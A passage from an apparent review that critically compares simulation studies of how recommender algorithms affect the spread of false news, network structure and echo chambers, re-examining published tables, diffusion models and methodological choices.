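| User-based | 13.86 | 54.57 | 51.62 | 1.82 | 41.59 | 38.20 |
| Item-based | 11.97 | 52.44 | 50.89 | 1.84 | 38.35 | 38.18 |
| Content-based | 7.25 | 48.02 | 50.29 | 1.66 | 36.73 | 38.12 |

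Popularity and the trust-network method are the top two in every column, and content-based filtering is always last. Item-based filtering spreads false items less than user-based filtering in five of the six columns, though on HealthStory the difference is often too small to matter.

The differences among the bottom four methods depend heavily on the diffusion model. On PolitiFact, matrix factorisation spreads a false item twice as far as content-based filtering under the threshold model, but only 1.17 times as far under the cascade model, where all four methods lie between 48% and 56%. The gap in percentage points is similar, at 7.7 under the threshold model and 8.3 under the cascade model. On HealthStory, the four methods are within 0.2 points of each other under the threshold model and within 0.1 under the profile model, but the cascade model leaves a gap of about five points.

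### Few false items, many seed users

Popularity-based recommenders spread false items far because they recommend the same item to many people at once. Suppose 100 users each get a list of ten items. If a popularity-based recommender puts the same false item in every list, then 10% of each list is false and that item has 100 seed users. If a personalised recommender puts three false items in each list, drawn from a pool of 60, then 30% of each list is false, but each false item has only five seed users on average.

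The real seed counts fit this account. On PolitiFact, popularity had 417 seed users and the trust-network method 188, while the other methods had fewer. On HealthStory the figures were 1,437 and 5,256. (Pathak and colleagues describe these numbers both as averages per item and as the users who received at least one false item. The second reading hardly fits collaborative filtering, which put more false items in its lists and still had fewer seeds.)

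Most of the spread under the popularity-based recommender therefore comes directly from the recommendation. In the PolitiFact network, the 417 seed users make up 40.6% of users, and followers add less than 12 points to reach 52.36%. In the HealthStory network, followers add 1.5 points to the 26.6% who start as seeds. If one in ten recipients shared the item, instead of all of them, the PolitiFact seeds would account for 4 points rather than 41.

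Each seed user brings in more people under the trust-network method. On PolitiFact, its 188 seeds bring in about 182 others, or nearly one each, while the popularity-based recommender's 417 bring in about 121. Diminishing returns probably explain part of this difference. Kempe and colleagues proved that in both standard models, an extra seed never adds more to a large group of seeds than to a smaller group within it, because some of the people it could reach are already sharing. Pathak and colleagues say false news spreads widely under the trust-network method because it tends to recommend the same items to people who follow each other. On HealthStory it gave nearly everyone the same false items, which they say were among the most popular in the dataset. It is unclear why the popularity-based recommender, which ranks by popularity directly, had barely a quarter as many seeds there.

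Expected spread measures how far a typical false story goes, not how much false news circulates. In the example of 100 users, the popularity-based recommender produces 100 shares of false stories before any follower shares them, and the personalised recommender produces 300. Fact-checkers might still prefer the popularity-based recommender, because they would have one story to debunk instead of 60. But a platform that wanted to reduce the total amount of false news could draw the wrong conclusion from the table.

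The averaging probably also makes the popularity-based recommender look worse. The PolitiFact lists have 10,280 places in total, so at most 24 false items could have 417 seeds each. The dataset has 322 false items, and the popularity-based recommender never recommends most of them. Counting each of those as a spread of zero would make the average much lower.

Tommasel and Menczer (2022), in *Do Recommender Systems Make Social Media More Susceptible to Misinformation Spreaders?*, found a similar mismatch between what was recommended and what spread, but they studied recommendations of accounts instead of news. When they recommended accounts by the content of their tweets, 37% of the recommended accounts were misinformation spreaders, against 16% when they recommended popular accounts. Yet after a simulation in which users could adopt their neighbours' behaviour, 20% of users were spreaders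 in the content-based case and 37% in the popularity case. Recommended spreaders influenced others only if they were well connected. This earlier finding comes from a single opinion model, but it supports the view that counting bad recommendations is a poor way to predict what happens in a network.

### Does the algorithm matter more than the diffusion model?

Pathak and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm influences spread more than the choice of diffusion model does. This holds for the order of the algorithms, at least at the top and bottom of the table, but not for the amount of spread on PolitiFact. Averaged over the three diffusion models, spread there ranges from 35% for content-based filtering to 65% for popularity. Averaged over the six algorithms, it varies more between diffusion models, from 23% for the threshold model to 58% for the cascade model.

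For the four methods at the bottom, the choice of diffusion model matters far more than the choice of algorithm. Switching from the threshold to the cascade model adds about 41 points to each method, while switching between the four algorithms changes the result by at most 8. Unless a platform knows how its users pass news on, it would learn very little from these figures about whether to choose item-based or user-based filtering.

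The HealthStory results support the conclusion better, but only because of the trust-network method's 99% result. Without that method, the averages range from 26% to 43% across algorithms and from 7% to 41% across diffusion models.

There is a more serious problem with comparing the columns. Pathak and colleagues explain the higher spread under the cascade model by saying that each person a user follows has a separate chance to influence them. With the usual settings, which are the only ones they give for the two standard models, this cannot be the reason. If k of the d people a user follows have shared an item, the probability that the user shares it is k/d under the threshold model and

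1 − (1 − 1/d)^k

under the cascade model. The second number is never larger than the first, as in the example of 50% and 44%. Kempe and colleagues showed that any cascade model of this kind can be rewritten as a threshold model. If every user then has the same random threshold in both versions, anyone who shares the item in the cascade also shares it under the linear threshold rule. So from the same seed users in the same network, the threshold model must spread an item at least as far on average.

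In an experiment by Kempe and colleagues on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers, the cascade model with these settings reached about 25% fewer people than the threshold model. On HealthStory, Pathak and colleagues report that the cascade model reached about 20 times as many people as the threshold model. They must have used different settings or a different procedure for at least one of the models.

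The default settings of NDlib, the simulation software, do not explain the published figures. Its *Independent Cascades* model gives each link a success probability of 0.1. The average PolitiFact sharer has about three followers and would therefore prompt only 0.3 others to share, which is too few to explain a spread of 48%. NDlib's default for the threshold model is also 0.1, so anyone who follows fewer than ten people would share an item as soon as one of them did. This would raise the spread, but the published figures for that model are surprisingly low.

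Whatever the settings were, a strong cascade would explain why the algorithms look so similar in the cascade columns. If a few seeds can set off most of the spread, it hardly matters which recommender supplied them. In another of their experiments, Kempe and colleagues gave every link a 10% chance of passing the cascade on. The first well-chosen seed reached almost a quarter of the network, and further seeds with many connections added almost nobody because the first had already reached the same people.

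The profile model's results are nearly identical across recommenders for a different reason. Its check against past shares can only reduce sharing, so with the same thresholds it should spread an item less far than the plain threshold model. But for content-based filtering on HealthStory, spread rises from 1.66% in the plain threshold model to 38.12% in the profile model. The increase must come from users who start sharing spontaneously and the people they influence. These users appear whichever algorithm made the lists, so the profile columns are of little use for comparing recommenders.

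Before this study, researchers had warned against relying on a single type of model. *Active and passive diffusion processes in complex networks* (Milli, Rossetti and Giannotti, 2018) found that models based only on peer pressure and models based only on individual choice give conflicting results, and proposed mixing them. *Heterogeneous Update Processes Shape Information Cascades in Social Networks* (2025) questions the assumption that everyone in a population spreads information in the same way. It mixes people who copy a random neighbour with people who wait until enough neighbours are active. A mixture seems more realistic than either column of the table, but the table doesn't show how the recommenders would compare under one.

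### Superspreaders

Pathak and colleagues also compared superspreaders, users whose past shares are at least 60% false, with everyone else. Superspreaders make up 636 of the 1,028 users on PolitiFact and 92 of the 5,406 on HealthStory.

Whether a user counts as a superspreader depends on the proportion of their shares that are false items, not the number. A user with five false items among seven shares is a superspreader, while a user with 40 among 80 is not, despite having shared eight times as many false items. In the PolitiFact dataset, where more than half of all shares are of false items, the label also covers most ordinary users.

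The researchers measured each group's influence by how much the spread fell when they removed that group's seed users. On PolitiFact, removing the superspreaders reduced the spread significantly more than removing everyone else. Superspreaders' expected spread was also higher, by 5.1% for content-based filtering and 11.2% for the trust-network method under the threshold model, but by only 1.4% and 5.1% under the cascade model. On HealthStory, the other users had more influence.

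Group size explains much of this, and Pathak and colleagues acknowledge that the larger group has more influence. When they raised the cut-off on PolitiFact to 90% or 100% false, superspreaders became the minority and their expected spread fell below that of the other users. Size does not explain everything, because on HealthStory ordinary users still had more influence after the researchers divided each group's influence by its size. However, that result could depend on the position of a few accounts, since the network has only 92 superspreaders and very few links.

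Recommendations also differed between superspreaders and other users. Collaborative filtering gave superspreaders many false items because their histories contained many. For the other PolitiFact users, the false share of its lists stayed at or below about 0.3 for most cut-offs, and it still ranked relevant items high. The popularity-based recommender instead gave superspreaders fewer false items than it gave other users. Pathak and colleagues suggest that superspreaders had already shared the popular false items, and a recommender leaves out items a user has already shared. This may also explain why the popularity-based lists contained so few false items overall, since most users in the dataset are superspreaders.

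Based on these results, they recommend that a platform with many superspreaders use content-based filtering for the superspreaders and collaborative filtering for everyone else. Where superspreaders are rare, as on HealthStory, they recommend content-based filtering for all users.

### The price of content-based filtering

Content-based filtering limits false news but is less accurate than collaborative filtering. In both datasets, its mean reciprocal rank was significantly lower than that of user-based filtering, item-based filtering and matrix factorisation, so the items people went on to share appeared lower in its lists or not at all. This lower accuracy was easier to accept on HealthStory, where content-based filtering still ranked relevant items higher than the popularity-based and trust-network methods did.

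Part of this loss of accuracy comes from how the study defines relevance. For each user, only the last item they shared counts as relevant, whether it was true or false. If that item was a hoax, an algorithm that ranks it first gets a perfect score for that user, and one that leaves it out gets zero. More than half of PolitiFact shares are false, so a method that avoids false news will lose accuracy for that reason alone. Scoring the algorithms only on users whose last share was true would give a fairer estimate of what users lose when an algorithm avoids false news.

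Later work by the same group built on these simulations. In *An Empirical Analysis of Intervention Strategies’ Effectiveness for Countering Misinformation Amplification*, Pathak and Spezzano (2024) kept the recommenders and added measures such as circuit breakers, which slow down items going viral, and accuracy nudges, which prompt people to think about whether something is true. These measures generally worked with both collaborative and content-based filtering, but how well they worked depended on how many users were keen to spread false news. In *Enhancing Interventions Against Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks*, Pathak (2025) introduced a diffusion model that accounts for the news item and the user as well as the network, and explored a recommender that prioritises trustworthy neighbours.

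## Agent-based simulation with a feedback loop

Pathak and colleagues followed false items after recommendation, but their recommenders did not learn from what happened next. Such learning creates a feedback loop, which can make a small early bias grow or fade. Jakobsen and colleagues included this loop in an agent-based model, which simulates many artificial users who follow set rules and interact step by step. In the model, presented at the Social Simulation Conference in 2025, popularity-based recommendation did worst, and item-based and content-based filtering did best. This ranking follows partly from rules the researchers wrote into the model.

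### The artificial network

The model has 200 agents: 180 regular users, 14 bots and 6 influencers. The average activity probability is 0.3 for regular users, 0.5 for influencers and 0.7 for bots. If these are the chances of acting at each step, the bots, which are 7% of the agents, produce about 15% of the activity. Bots are also highly prone to sharing false news, while influencers are more selective.

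Agents are more likely to follow others whose preferences resemble their own. They have six followers on average, and influencers have about 20 times as many as regular users. This works out to about four followers per regular user and nearly 80 per influencer, so the six influencers hold roughly 40% of all follower links. Neither the links nor the preferences change during the simulation.

The simulation starts with 400 news items, 40 of them false, and runs for 600 steps. At each step, every user receives ten recommendations as well as posts from the accounts they follow, and can post new items. The researchers ran the comparison five times, giving each recommender the same starting conditions.

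### Infection and the sharing rule

The model adapts its states from the SIR model in epidemiology, in which people are susceptible until they catch a disease, infected while they have it, and then recovered and usually immune. Jakobsen and colleagues drop the recovered state and add an exposed one. Exposed users have seen a false item, and infected users have engaged with one. In disease models, "exposed" normally means that a person has caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on. After 40 steps, an infected user can become exposed or susceptible again, depending on whether their feed contains false news, and can later be infected by the same kind of story. Because nobody becomes immune, there are always people who can be infected or reinfected, whereas an SIR model can run out of them.

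Whether a user shares an item depends on a product of three numbers:

sharing score = topic match × the user's credibility factor × the item's current engagement, capped at 1.5

The topic match is the cosine similarity between the item's topic vector and the user's preferences. Jakobsen and colleagues call the middle term credibility in their table and naivety in their text, so it presumably measures how readily the user accepts what they read. They do not say whether the score is a probability of sharing or has to pass a threshold before the user shares the item.

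Suppose a user has a factor of 0.5 and sees two new items, one true and one false, that both match their interests at 0.8. The true item starts with an engagement of 1.0 and scores 0.40, while the false one starts at 1.5 and scores 0.60. Without further shares, the false item's engagement takes about four steps to fall to 1.0.

### The results

The table gives the averages for each recommender, with the ratio difference measured against the pool of available items.

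| | Infection rate | Ratio difference | Misinformation count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-based | 0.263 | −0.012 | 11.078 |
| Item-based | 0.267 | −0.018 | 10.599 |
| User-based | 0.398 | 0.007 | 11.959 |
| Random | 0.405 | 0.002 | 11.985 |
| Popularity-based | 0.476 | 0.058 | 13.640 |

The popularity-based recommender performs worst on all three measures. Item-based and content-based filtering are the top two on each, and user-based filtering performs almost the same as random choice. Jakobsen and colleagues write that user-based filtering improves on random choice by 0.07% in infection rate, but the table implies 0.7 percentage points.

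The unit of the misinformation count is unclear, because the averages are too high for one list of ten recommendations and far too low for the whole run. Each user receives 6,000 recommendations in 600 steps, so random choice from a pool that is 10% false would give about 600 false recommendations, not 12.

Assuming a different fixed list length does not solve the problem. If 10% of the pool is false, the ratio differences imply that 10.2% of random recommendations and 15.8% of popularity-based ones are false. The counts would then come from about 118 random recommendations but only 86 popularity-based ones. The false share of the pool may also have changed as bots posted new items, since the 10% describes only the starting items. The counts can still be used to compare the five recommenders if they all use the same unit, but they do not show how much false news a user saw.

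### Popularity and the head start for false news

Jakobsen and colleagues attribute the popularity result to virality. False news is more engaging in their model, so it becomes popular and the recommender quickly shows it to a large part of the network. The ratio difference for popularity rises in short spikes as individual false stories become very popular and then fade, which is consistent with this explanation.

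A later paper, *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026), supports the part about the recommender. It simulated 1,000 agents who picked posts from their feeds at random, so no post was more appealing than another. Under popularity ranking, only 1.8% of posts ever appeared in anyone's feed, compared with 99.4% under user-based filtering. For posts two hours old, the rank correlation between the engagement they had received and their later exposure was 0.98 under popularity ranking but stayed below 0.03 under user-based filtering. A post that gets more engagement early by chance can therefore keep getting more exposure under a popularity-based recommender.

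Their model does not label posts as true or false, so it cannot show which kind tends to get the early lead. Jakobsen and colleagues assumed that false items lead, giving them higher starting engagement. Under popularity, this extra engagement makes false items rank higher and makes users who see them more likely to share them. Under random choice, it still makes sharing more likely but does not affect which items users see. The bots share false items more often, which further raises the engagement of those items.

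In a model with different assumptions, popularity-based ranking can improve information quality. In *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026) gave each message a quality between −1 and 1 and had agents reshare only messages above their own quality threshold. On a follower network like Twitter's, switching from a chronological feed to a popularity-based one raised the average quality of what agents saw from 0.423 to 0.482. This happened because messages with more engagement in this model tend to be of higher quality, so ranking by popularity favors better messages.

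On an open feed like TikTok's, where any message can reach anyone, the same switch reduced average quality from 0.382 to 0.032. The recommender locked in whatever came first rather than favouring bad messages, and average quality ranged from −0.243 to 0.439 across ten runs. This suggests that without the head start and the bots, the ratio difference in Jakobsen and colleagues' popularity result would probably be close to zero on average, although single runs or periods could still be far from it.

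Data from X, formerly Twitter, give only limited support for the 1.5 value. Li and Gao found that posts linking to credible outlets drew more total engagement during the 2024 US election campaign than posts linking to low-credibility ones. But total engagement depends partly on how many people see a post, while the 1.5 is meant to represent how appealing a story is to someone who sees it. The assumption could still be right for some kinds of false news. However, a simulation that assumes this value cannot also be evidence for it, and Jakobsen and colleagues report no run in which true and false items start equal.

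### Do naive users end up in clusters?

Jakobsen and colleagues propose that user-based filtering groups naive users together. Once one of them engages with a false story, the recommender shows it to the others, and it spreads easily among people inclined to accept it. This could happen on a real platform, where people who believe one conspiracy theory often share material about others.

It is less clear that user-based filtering groups naive users together in the model. It groups people by what they have shared and has no data on their naivety. The sharing rule, as printed, multiplies the scores of true and false items alike by the naivety factor. If the score is a probability, a naive user who likes health news shares more health news of both kinds, so their history is more like other health readers' histories than like that of a naive user who likes politics.

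If the score has to pass a threshold, the rule can have the opposite effect. With a threshold of 0.5, a user with a factor of 0.5 would share the false item from the earlier example (score 0.60) but not the true one (0.40). A more naive user with a factor of 0.7 would share both, because their scores would be 0.84 and 0.56. The more cautious user's history would then contain a higher proportion of false news. Clusters could more plausibly form around the bots, which share a lot of false news and would therefore resemble one another and anyone who had shared the same stories.

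The results do not show a strong cluster effect either. User-based filtering has a slightly lower infection rate than random choice, and clusters that helped false news spread should raise it. The overall rate could still hide such clusters if naive users saw more false news and everyone else saw less. Separate rates for naive and cautious users would show whether this happened, but Jakobsen and colleagues report only the overall rate.

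### Why item-based and content-based filtering did well

Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that item-based and content-based filtering perform alike because both focus on the content itself, but only content-based filtering does. Item-based collaborative filtering uses data on who shared an item, not on what the item is about. Since people in this model share what matches their interests, the shares would gradually reveal the topics, and the two methods could end up recommending similar things.

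But even perfect knowledge of topics would not identify false news. The researchers do not report that false items cover different topics from true ones. If the topics are the same, content-based filtering should recommend false items about as often as random choice does. Its ratio difference of −0.012 is close to what random choice would give, and with only 40 false items at the start, a chance imbalance in their topics could explain the small gap.

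Item-based filtering had the lowest ratio difference, −0.018, and recommended slightly less false news as the simulation went on. Jakobsen and colleagues think it learned to distinguish high-quality from low-quality content as it got more data. The recommender has no measure of quality, so something else about the false items must have lowered their scores.

One possible explanation is the division in the item similarity formula, which penalises items with many sharers. False items start with more engagement, so they should collect more shares and incur a growing penalty. If so, the head start that makes popularity look bad also makes item-based filtering look good. Another possible explanation is that the bots share many false items that regular users ignore, in which case those items may seldom have sharers in common with what a regular user has shared. Starting all items at 1.0 and then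 removing the bots would show how much each effect contributes.

The item-based result conflicts mainly with the findings of Pathak and colleagues, whose item-based lists contained more false items than their popularity-based lists. The researchers present the result as contrary to earlier studies, but Fernández and colleagues had already judged item-based filtering to be one of the safer methods.

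Content-based filtering also had an advantage that no real system has. It used each agent's actual preference vector, which also determines what the agent shares. A real platform has to infer people's interests from their behaviour, as did the collaborative filters in the simulation, which started with little data. If content-based filtering had to build profiles from past shares, it would probably be worse at finding what users like. It is harder to predict whether it would also spread more false news, because item-based filtering learned only from behaviour and still reached almost the same infection rate.

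### A third less infection with almost as many false items

Compared with random choice, content-based filtering reduces the infection rate by 35% but the number of false items recommended by only 8%. Item-based filtering reduces them by 34% and 12%. Popularity-based recommendation raises them by more similar amounts, 18% and 14%. Recommending fewer false items therefore seems to explain only a small part of why content-based and item-based filtering, the two best methods, reduce the infection rate.

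The gap is even larger than these percentages suggest, because the infection rate does not rise in proportion to how often people engage with false news. Assume that all users are alike and that each infection lasts exactly 40 steps. Then

infection rate = 40 / (40 + average wait before the next infection)

An infection rate of 0.405 implies an average wait of 59 steps under random choice, and the rate of 0.263 for content-based filtering implies 112 steps. Uninfected users would thus engage with false news about half as often with content-based filtering, even though they receive 92% as many false recommendations.

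Sharing among followers does not easily explain this. Sharing lets a false item infect more people than recommendations alone would, but if each share leads to the same number of further shares under both recommenders, an 8% cut in exposure should still reduce infections by about 8%. The sharing rule does not explain it either. Content-based filtering recommends the items that best match a user's interests, and a good match raises the sharing score, so each false item it recommends should be more likely to infect someone than a randomly chosen false item.

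Repetition could explain the gap. Preferences and topic vectors never change, so a content-based list stays the same until a better-matching item appears or the recommender removes something. A user could see the same false item at every step and ignore it each time while its engagement decays. Each repeat would raise the count without infecting the user.

Repetition would also spread the exposure less evenly. A list of ten drawn once at random from a pool that is 10% false has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of containing no false items, so about a third of users would receive no false recommendations for as long as their lists stayed the same. With a new random list at every step, practically everyone would receive at least one within 40 steps. Both cases average one false recommendation per list, but their infection rates could be very different.

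This explanation holds only if the recommender can show a user the same item more than once, and Jakobsen and colleagues do not say whether it can. Counting how many different false items each user received, and how many users received none, would test the explanation. If repetition is the cause, content-based filtering would lose much of its advantage on a platform that avoids showing people the same post twice.

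### Five runs and hand-picked parameters

The study reports averages over five runs but not how much the runs varied. The gaps in infection rate between content-based and item-based filtering (0.004) and between user-based filtering and random choice (0.007) could easily be chance. The gap of more than 0.13 between the two best methods and random choice looks much less likely to be chance, though we can't tell how unlikely without the variation between runs.

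The wide range in Saeed and colleagues' open-feed results shows that simulations of popularity-based recommendation particularly need many runs. Results from the model by Jakobsen and colleagues should vary less, because engagement decays quickly and new items keep replacing old ones at the top, so each average over 600 steps covers many popular stories. But the runs all use the same network, in which six influencers have a large part of the audience, and drawing different influencers might change the results.

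The researchers chose the proportions of bots, influencers and false news, and the number of followers, by their own judgement because they found too little published research to base them on. They chose ten recommendations per step partly so that changes would appear sooner. They disclose these choices but do not report how the ranking changes with other values. Newer simulations include more of these tests. Li and Gao, for example, repeated their main comparison in 46 variations.

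Morini and colleagues varied the feed size, post lifetime, simulation length, number of agents and network shape. The popularity-based recommender still concentrated exposure on a few posts, and user-based filtering still spread it widely. But the size of the effects changed, especially when the population grew from 1,000 to as many as 10,000 agents. A model with 200 agents may therefore rank the recommenders correctly but estimate the differences between them poorly.

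### Feeds sorted by belief

Anna Gausen, Wayne Luk and Ce Guo published an earlier agent-based comparison in 2022. They tested feeds that rank posts at random, by date, by popularity and by belief. The belief-based feed ranks posts by how close their authors' beliefs are to the user's, with the closest first.

The belief-based feed in the 2022 model matches posts to the user's beliefs. Someone inclined to believe a false story sees more posts from others who believe it, which could help the story spread. Content-based filtering in Jakobsen and colleagues' newer model matches posts to the user's interests, so someone interested in health sees more health news, whether it is true or false. A real content-based recommender could do either. If it works from the words of an article, a user who has shared several articles claiming that vaccines are dangerous may get more of them, because they share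 claims as well as a topic.

The two models also treat infection differently. *An Approach to Sociotechnical Transparency of Social Media Algorithms Using Agent-Based Modelling*, a 2024 follow-up by Gausen, Guo and Luk, describes an extended version in which each run follows a single tweet. An agent is susceptible to the story, believes it and passes it on, or rejects it and will not retweet it later. Rejection works like immunity, so there may eventually be no susceptible agents left. An agent who sees a post also updates their belief by Bayes' rule, which combines an earlier belief with new evidence. Users in Jakobsen and colleagues' model have no beliefs to update, and engaging with a false item does not change how open they are to the next one.

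Gausen and colleagues also fitted their models to real retweets, which Jakobsen and colleagues did not attempt. The 2022 model's error was 25% of the range in the data. The extended version reduced this to between 5% and 9% for three sets of 50 tweets from February 2023, about an earthquake in Turkey, the Brit Awards and a balloon incident. It combines the four ways of ranking, using weights fitted to the retweets. For the earthquake, the weights were 49.8% for belief and 42.6% for popularity. For the Brit Awards, random ranking had about half the weight.

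These weights are only indirect evidence of what Twitter's recommender did. Gausen and colleagues had no record of what appeared in people's feeds, and they used the same retweets to set each tweet's sharing probabilities and to judge the model's fit. A model tuned this way can reproduce the number of retweets even if its recommender differs from Twitter's. The large random weight for the Brit Awards could mean that Twitter's ranking was close to random on that topic, but it could equally reflect everything the model leaves out.

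### Echo chambers without a direct measure

None of Jakobsen and colleagues' three measures shows whether users mostly hear from like-minded people. Gausen and colleagues' 2022 study examined how the choice of recommender affects whether echo chambers form. The study concluded that algorithms which increase engagement can lead to echo chambers and polarisation, according to *Paper by Anna Gausen* (2023), a summary by her doctoral training centre, UKRI Safe and Trusted AI.

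Jakobsen and colleagues could have measured echo chambers directly even with fixed preferences. They could have calculated how many of a user's recommended posts came from accounts with similar preferences, and compared this with random choice. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a simulation that takes direct measurements with fixed opinions. Its 100 agents are run by large language models and read and write posts as text, and each has a fixed opinion on whether governments should regulate advanced AI. The simulation measures how connected agents with the same opinion are and how much of the interaction stays within one camp. It also varies the feed size, the agents' memory and the starting network, among other things, to see whether the result depends on them.

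A single measure of an echo chamber might still not be enough. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports another simulation with language-model agents, who saw posts from neighbours with similar beliefs, neighbours with opposing beliefs or neighbours chosen at random. Opposing posts greatly reduced polarisation compared with similar ones, so by that measure they weakened the echo chamber, but they also left neighbours agreeing slightly more. An index of agreement between neighbours ended at 0.412 with opposing posts, 0.447 with random ones and 0.382 with similar ones.

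The fixed network is a more basic limit on what Jakobsen and colleagues could find. Their agents start by following people with similar preferences and never follow or unfollow anyone afterwards, so a recommender can change which stories circulate in these groups but cannot create a new group or move an existing one further from the rest. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) lists newer models, such as Unicoon and PolicySim, that combine recommenders with connections that change as the agents interact.

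## Networks formed by recommended accounts and posts

Jakobsen and colleagues kept their network fixed, but other researchers let the recommender reshape it by suggesting accounts to follow or by choosing whose posts people see and pass on. Muñoz, Barba-Rojas and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Recommendation Algorithms in the Formation of Disinformation Networks*, compared the simulated retweet networks that 12 algorithms produced. They warned particularly about content-based methods, but their own figures give this warning little support, and these methods had done well in the simulations by Pathak and colleagues and by Jakobsen and colleagues.

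### From tweets to a network of retweets

The data cover Spanish-speaking Twitter from 2019 to August 2022. Muñoz, Díez and Bellogín (2024) collected them for an earlier study, *Modeling Disinformation Networks on Twitter*. They found 513 active accounts that had shared at least five links from fact-checkers' databases or known disinformation sites. They picked 275 of these by hand, favouring the most active and consistent, and added 275 journalists for comparison. The labels apply to accounts, so a true story posted by a disinformation account counts the same as a hoax.

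The simulation treats each week separately:

1. Each algorithm trains on real retweets from the previous two weeks and on 70% of the current week's posts.
2. A record of who retweeted whom in earlier weeks determines which posts the algorithm may rank for each user.
3. Each user gets a list of ten posts, about three quarters of them from earlier weeks.
4. Simulated users retweet some of these posts, with a probability that falls from the top of the list to the bottom.
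5. If A retweets a post by B, the network gains a link from A to B.

As described, the fourth step depends only on a post's position, so a simulated user is as likely to retweet a badly chosen post at the top of the list as a well chosen one. The network therefore shows whose posts an algorithm ranks highly, but it is little evidence of what people would choose to spread. The simulation also has no feedback loop, because the algorithms train on real retweets every week.

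### Density, efficiency and modularity

Three measures describe how tightly a network holds together:

density = number of links / number of possible links

efficiency = average of 1/d over all ordered pairs of accounts

modularity = share of links inside communities − share expected if the links fell at random

Here d is the number of steps on the shortest path from one account to another, and a pair with no path counts as 0.

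Suppose four accounts form a circle, with links from A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. These are 4 of the 12 possible links, so the density is 0.33. Each account reaches the others in one, two and three steps, so efficiency is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or 0.61. If A and B instead link only to each other, and C and D do the same, the density is still 0.33. But nothing can pass between the two pairs, so efficiency falls to 0.33 and modularity rises from 0 to 0.5.

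A group that spreads stories fast should have high density, high efficiency and low modularity. The real weekly networks fit this pattern. Muñoz, Díez and Bellogín found that disinformation accounts had higher average efficiency than journalists (0.042 versus 0.015) and lower modularity (0.65 versus 0.78).

However, these measures can't show whether a group is closed, because that depends on how much its members hear from outsiders. Muñoz and colleagues calculated the figures below on networks that included only the disinformation side, so the figures also can't show whether an algorithm draws new people into the group.

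### Do text-based recommenders build tighter networks?

The table gives weekly averages for five of the 12 algorithms. Word2Vec and LIWC are content-based. Word2Vec represents words as vectors, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. LIWC calculates the percentage of a text's words in categories such as emotions and social concerns. DeepRank is a neural network that combines the text of posts with the connections between users.

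| | Efficiency | Density | Modularity | Accounts | Links | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.059 | 0.005 | 0.829 | 416 | 875 | 0.037 |
| User-based | 0.061 | 0.006 | 0.801 | 357 | 805 | 0.043 |
| DeepRank | 0.055 | 0.007 | 0.793 | 338 | 758 | 0.083 |
| Word2Vec | 0.047 | 0.005 | 0.858 | 416 | 838 | 0.211 |
| LIWC | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.846 | 408 | 648 | 0.178 |

(The networks contain more than 275 accounts, so they presumably include others that the labelled accounts retweeted.)

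Word2Vec produces a less efficient network than random choice, with the same density and a stronger division into communities. By the study's criteria, it helps a disinformation network less than random choice does. The text-based methods also differ sharply from one another. LIWC has the lowest efficiency of all 12 algorithms, and a version of Word2Vec that also uses details such as follower counts has an efficiency of only 0.025. These results give little support for a general warning about content-based methods.

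The algorithms differed in the same way in how many links they produced from journalists to disinformation accounts. Word2Vec produced 3,211, about as many as random choice (3,225), while LIWC produced 1,290, the fewest of any algorithm. Random choice also exposed journalists to the most tweets from disinformation accounts.

The better reason to worry about Word2Vec is that it was the most accurate of the 12 algorithms, so a platform might use it, whereas nobody would run a feed on random choice. Muñoz and colleagues also conclude that more accurate algorithms often build networks more susceptible to disinformation. But across their 12 algorithms, the correlation of accuracy with efficiency is about −0.2 and with density about 0.05. With so few algorithms, neither differs meaningfully from zero.

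They consider DeepRank the biggest contributor to disinformation networks, and their case against it is stronger. Its network has the highest density and the lowest modularity. But it has fewer links than the random network, and is denser only because those links join fewer accounts. DeepRank concentrates attention on a small core and leaves more accounts out, which could help a coordinated campaign but could also limit its reach.

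User-based filtering has the highest efficiency, but its accuracy is barely above chance. Like random choice, it may be efficient because links to poorly matched accounts can act as shortcuts between distant parts of a network. Muñoz and colleagues say that random choice connects users who would never meet in reality, though this is hard to reconcile with the filter in the second step.

None of the 12 algorithms produced a network resembling a real disinformation network. The clustering coefficient, which measures how often two accounts connected to the same third account are also connected to each other, averaged 0.187 in the real weekly networks of disinformation accounts and never exceeded 0.024 in the simulated ones. Modularity was also higher in every simulated network than in the real ones. High efficiency in this simulation is therefore weak evidence of a tightly connected group.

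The study also can't be used to test the finding that popularity-based recommendation spreads false news furthest. Its abstract mentions popularity-based methods, but the 12 algorithms include neither these nor item-based filtering. An earlier study, *Analyzing the interplay between diversity of news recommendations* (2024), did include popularity-based methods. On two Twitter datasets, collaborative and content-based methods gave more varied lists than popularity-based and network-based ones, and the false news they recommended spread less.

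### Recommending accounts to follow

Social networks also recommend people, in features such as Facebook's "People You May Know". In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021) simulated how such recommendations affect networks that start out divided to different degrees.

The simulated networks had 400 accounts and about 5,500 follow links, and each account had an opinion between 0 and 1. The networks started with different levels of homophily and segregation. Homophily is the probability that an account takes its community's opinion instead of a random one. Segregation, called modularity in the study, sets how many links stay inside communities. A network can have one without the other, for example when accounts in each community agree but follow many outsiders.

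At each step, every user interacts with two others. Usually these are users they already follow, but sometimes the recommender proposes a new one. If the user accepts, they follow the new user and drop an old one at random. The interaction can then change the user's opinion. In one version of the model, users move a fifth of the way towards the other user's opinion if the two opinions differ by less than 0.2, and otherwise ignore it. In the other version, users share evidence on a factual question, such as whether a new drug works better than an old one.

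To measure echo chambers, Cinus and colleagues correlated each account's opinion with the average opinion of the accounts it follows. To measure polarisation, they used a score that is high when someone moving at random from account to account tends to stay on one side of the debate. Both measures run from −1 to 1. The table shows how much Personalized PageRank changed them under the first opinion model, compared with runs without a recommender. This recommender suggests the accounts that a random walk starting from the user reaches most often.

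| Homophily | Segregation | Change in echo chambers | Change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.2) | Low (0.05) | −0.03 | +0.13 |
| Low (0.2) | High (0.95) | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| High (0.8) | Low (0.05) | +0.08 | +0.13 |
| High (0.8) | High (0.95) | 0.00 | +0.02 |

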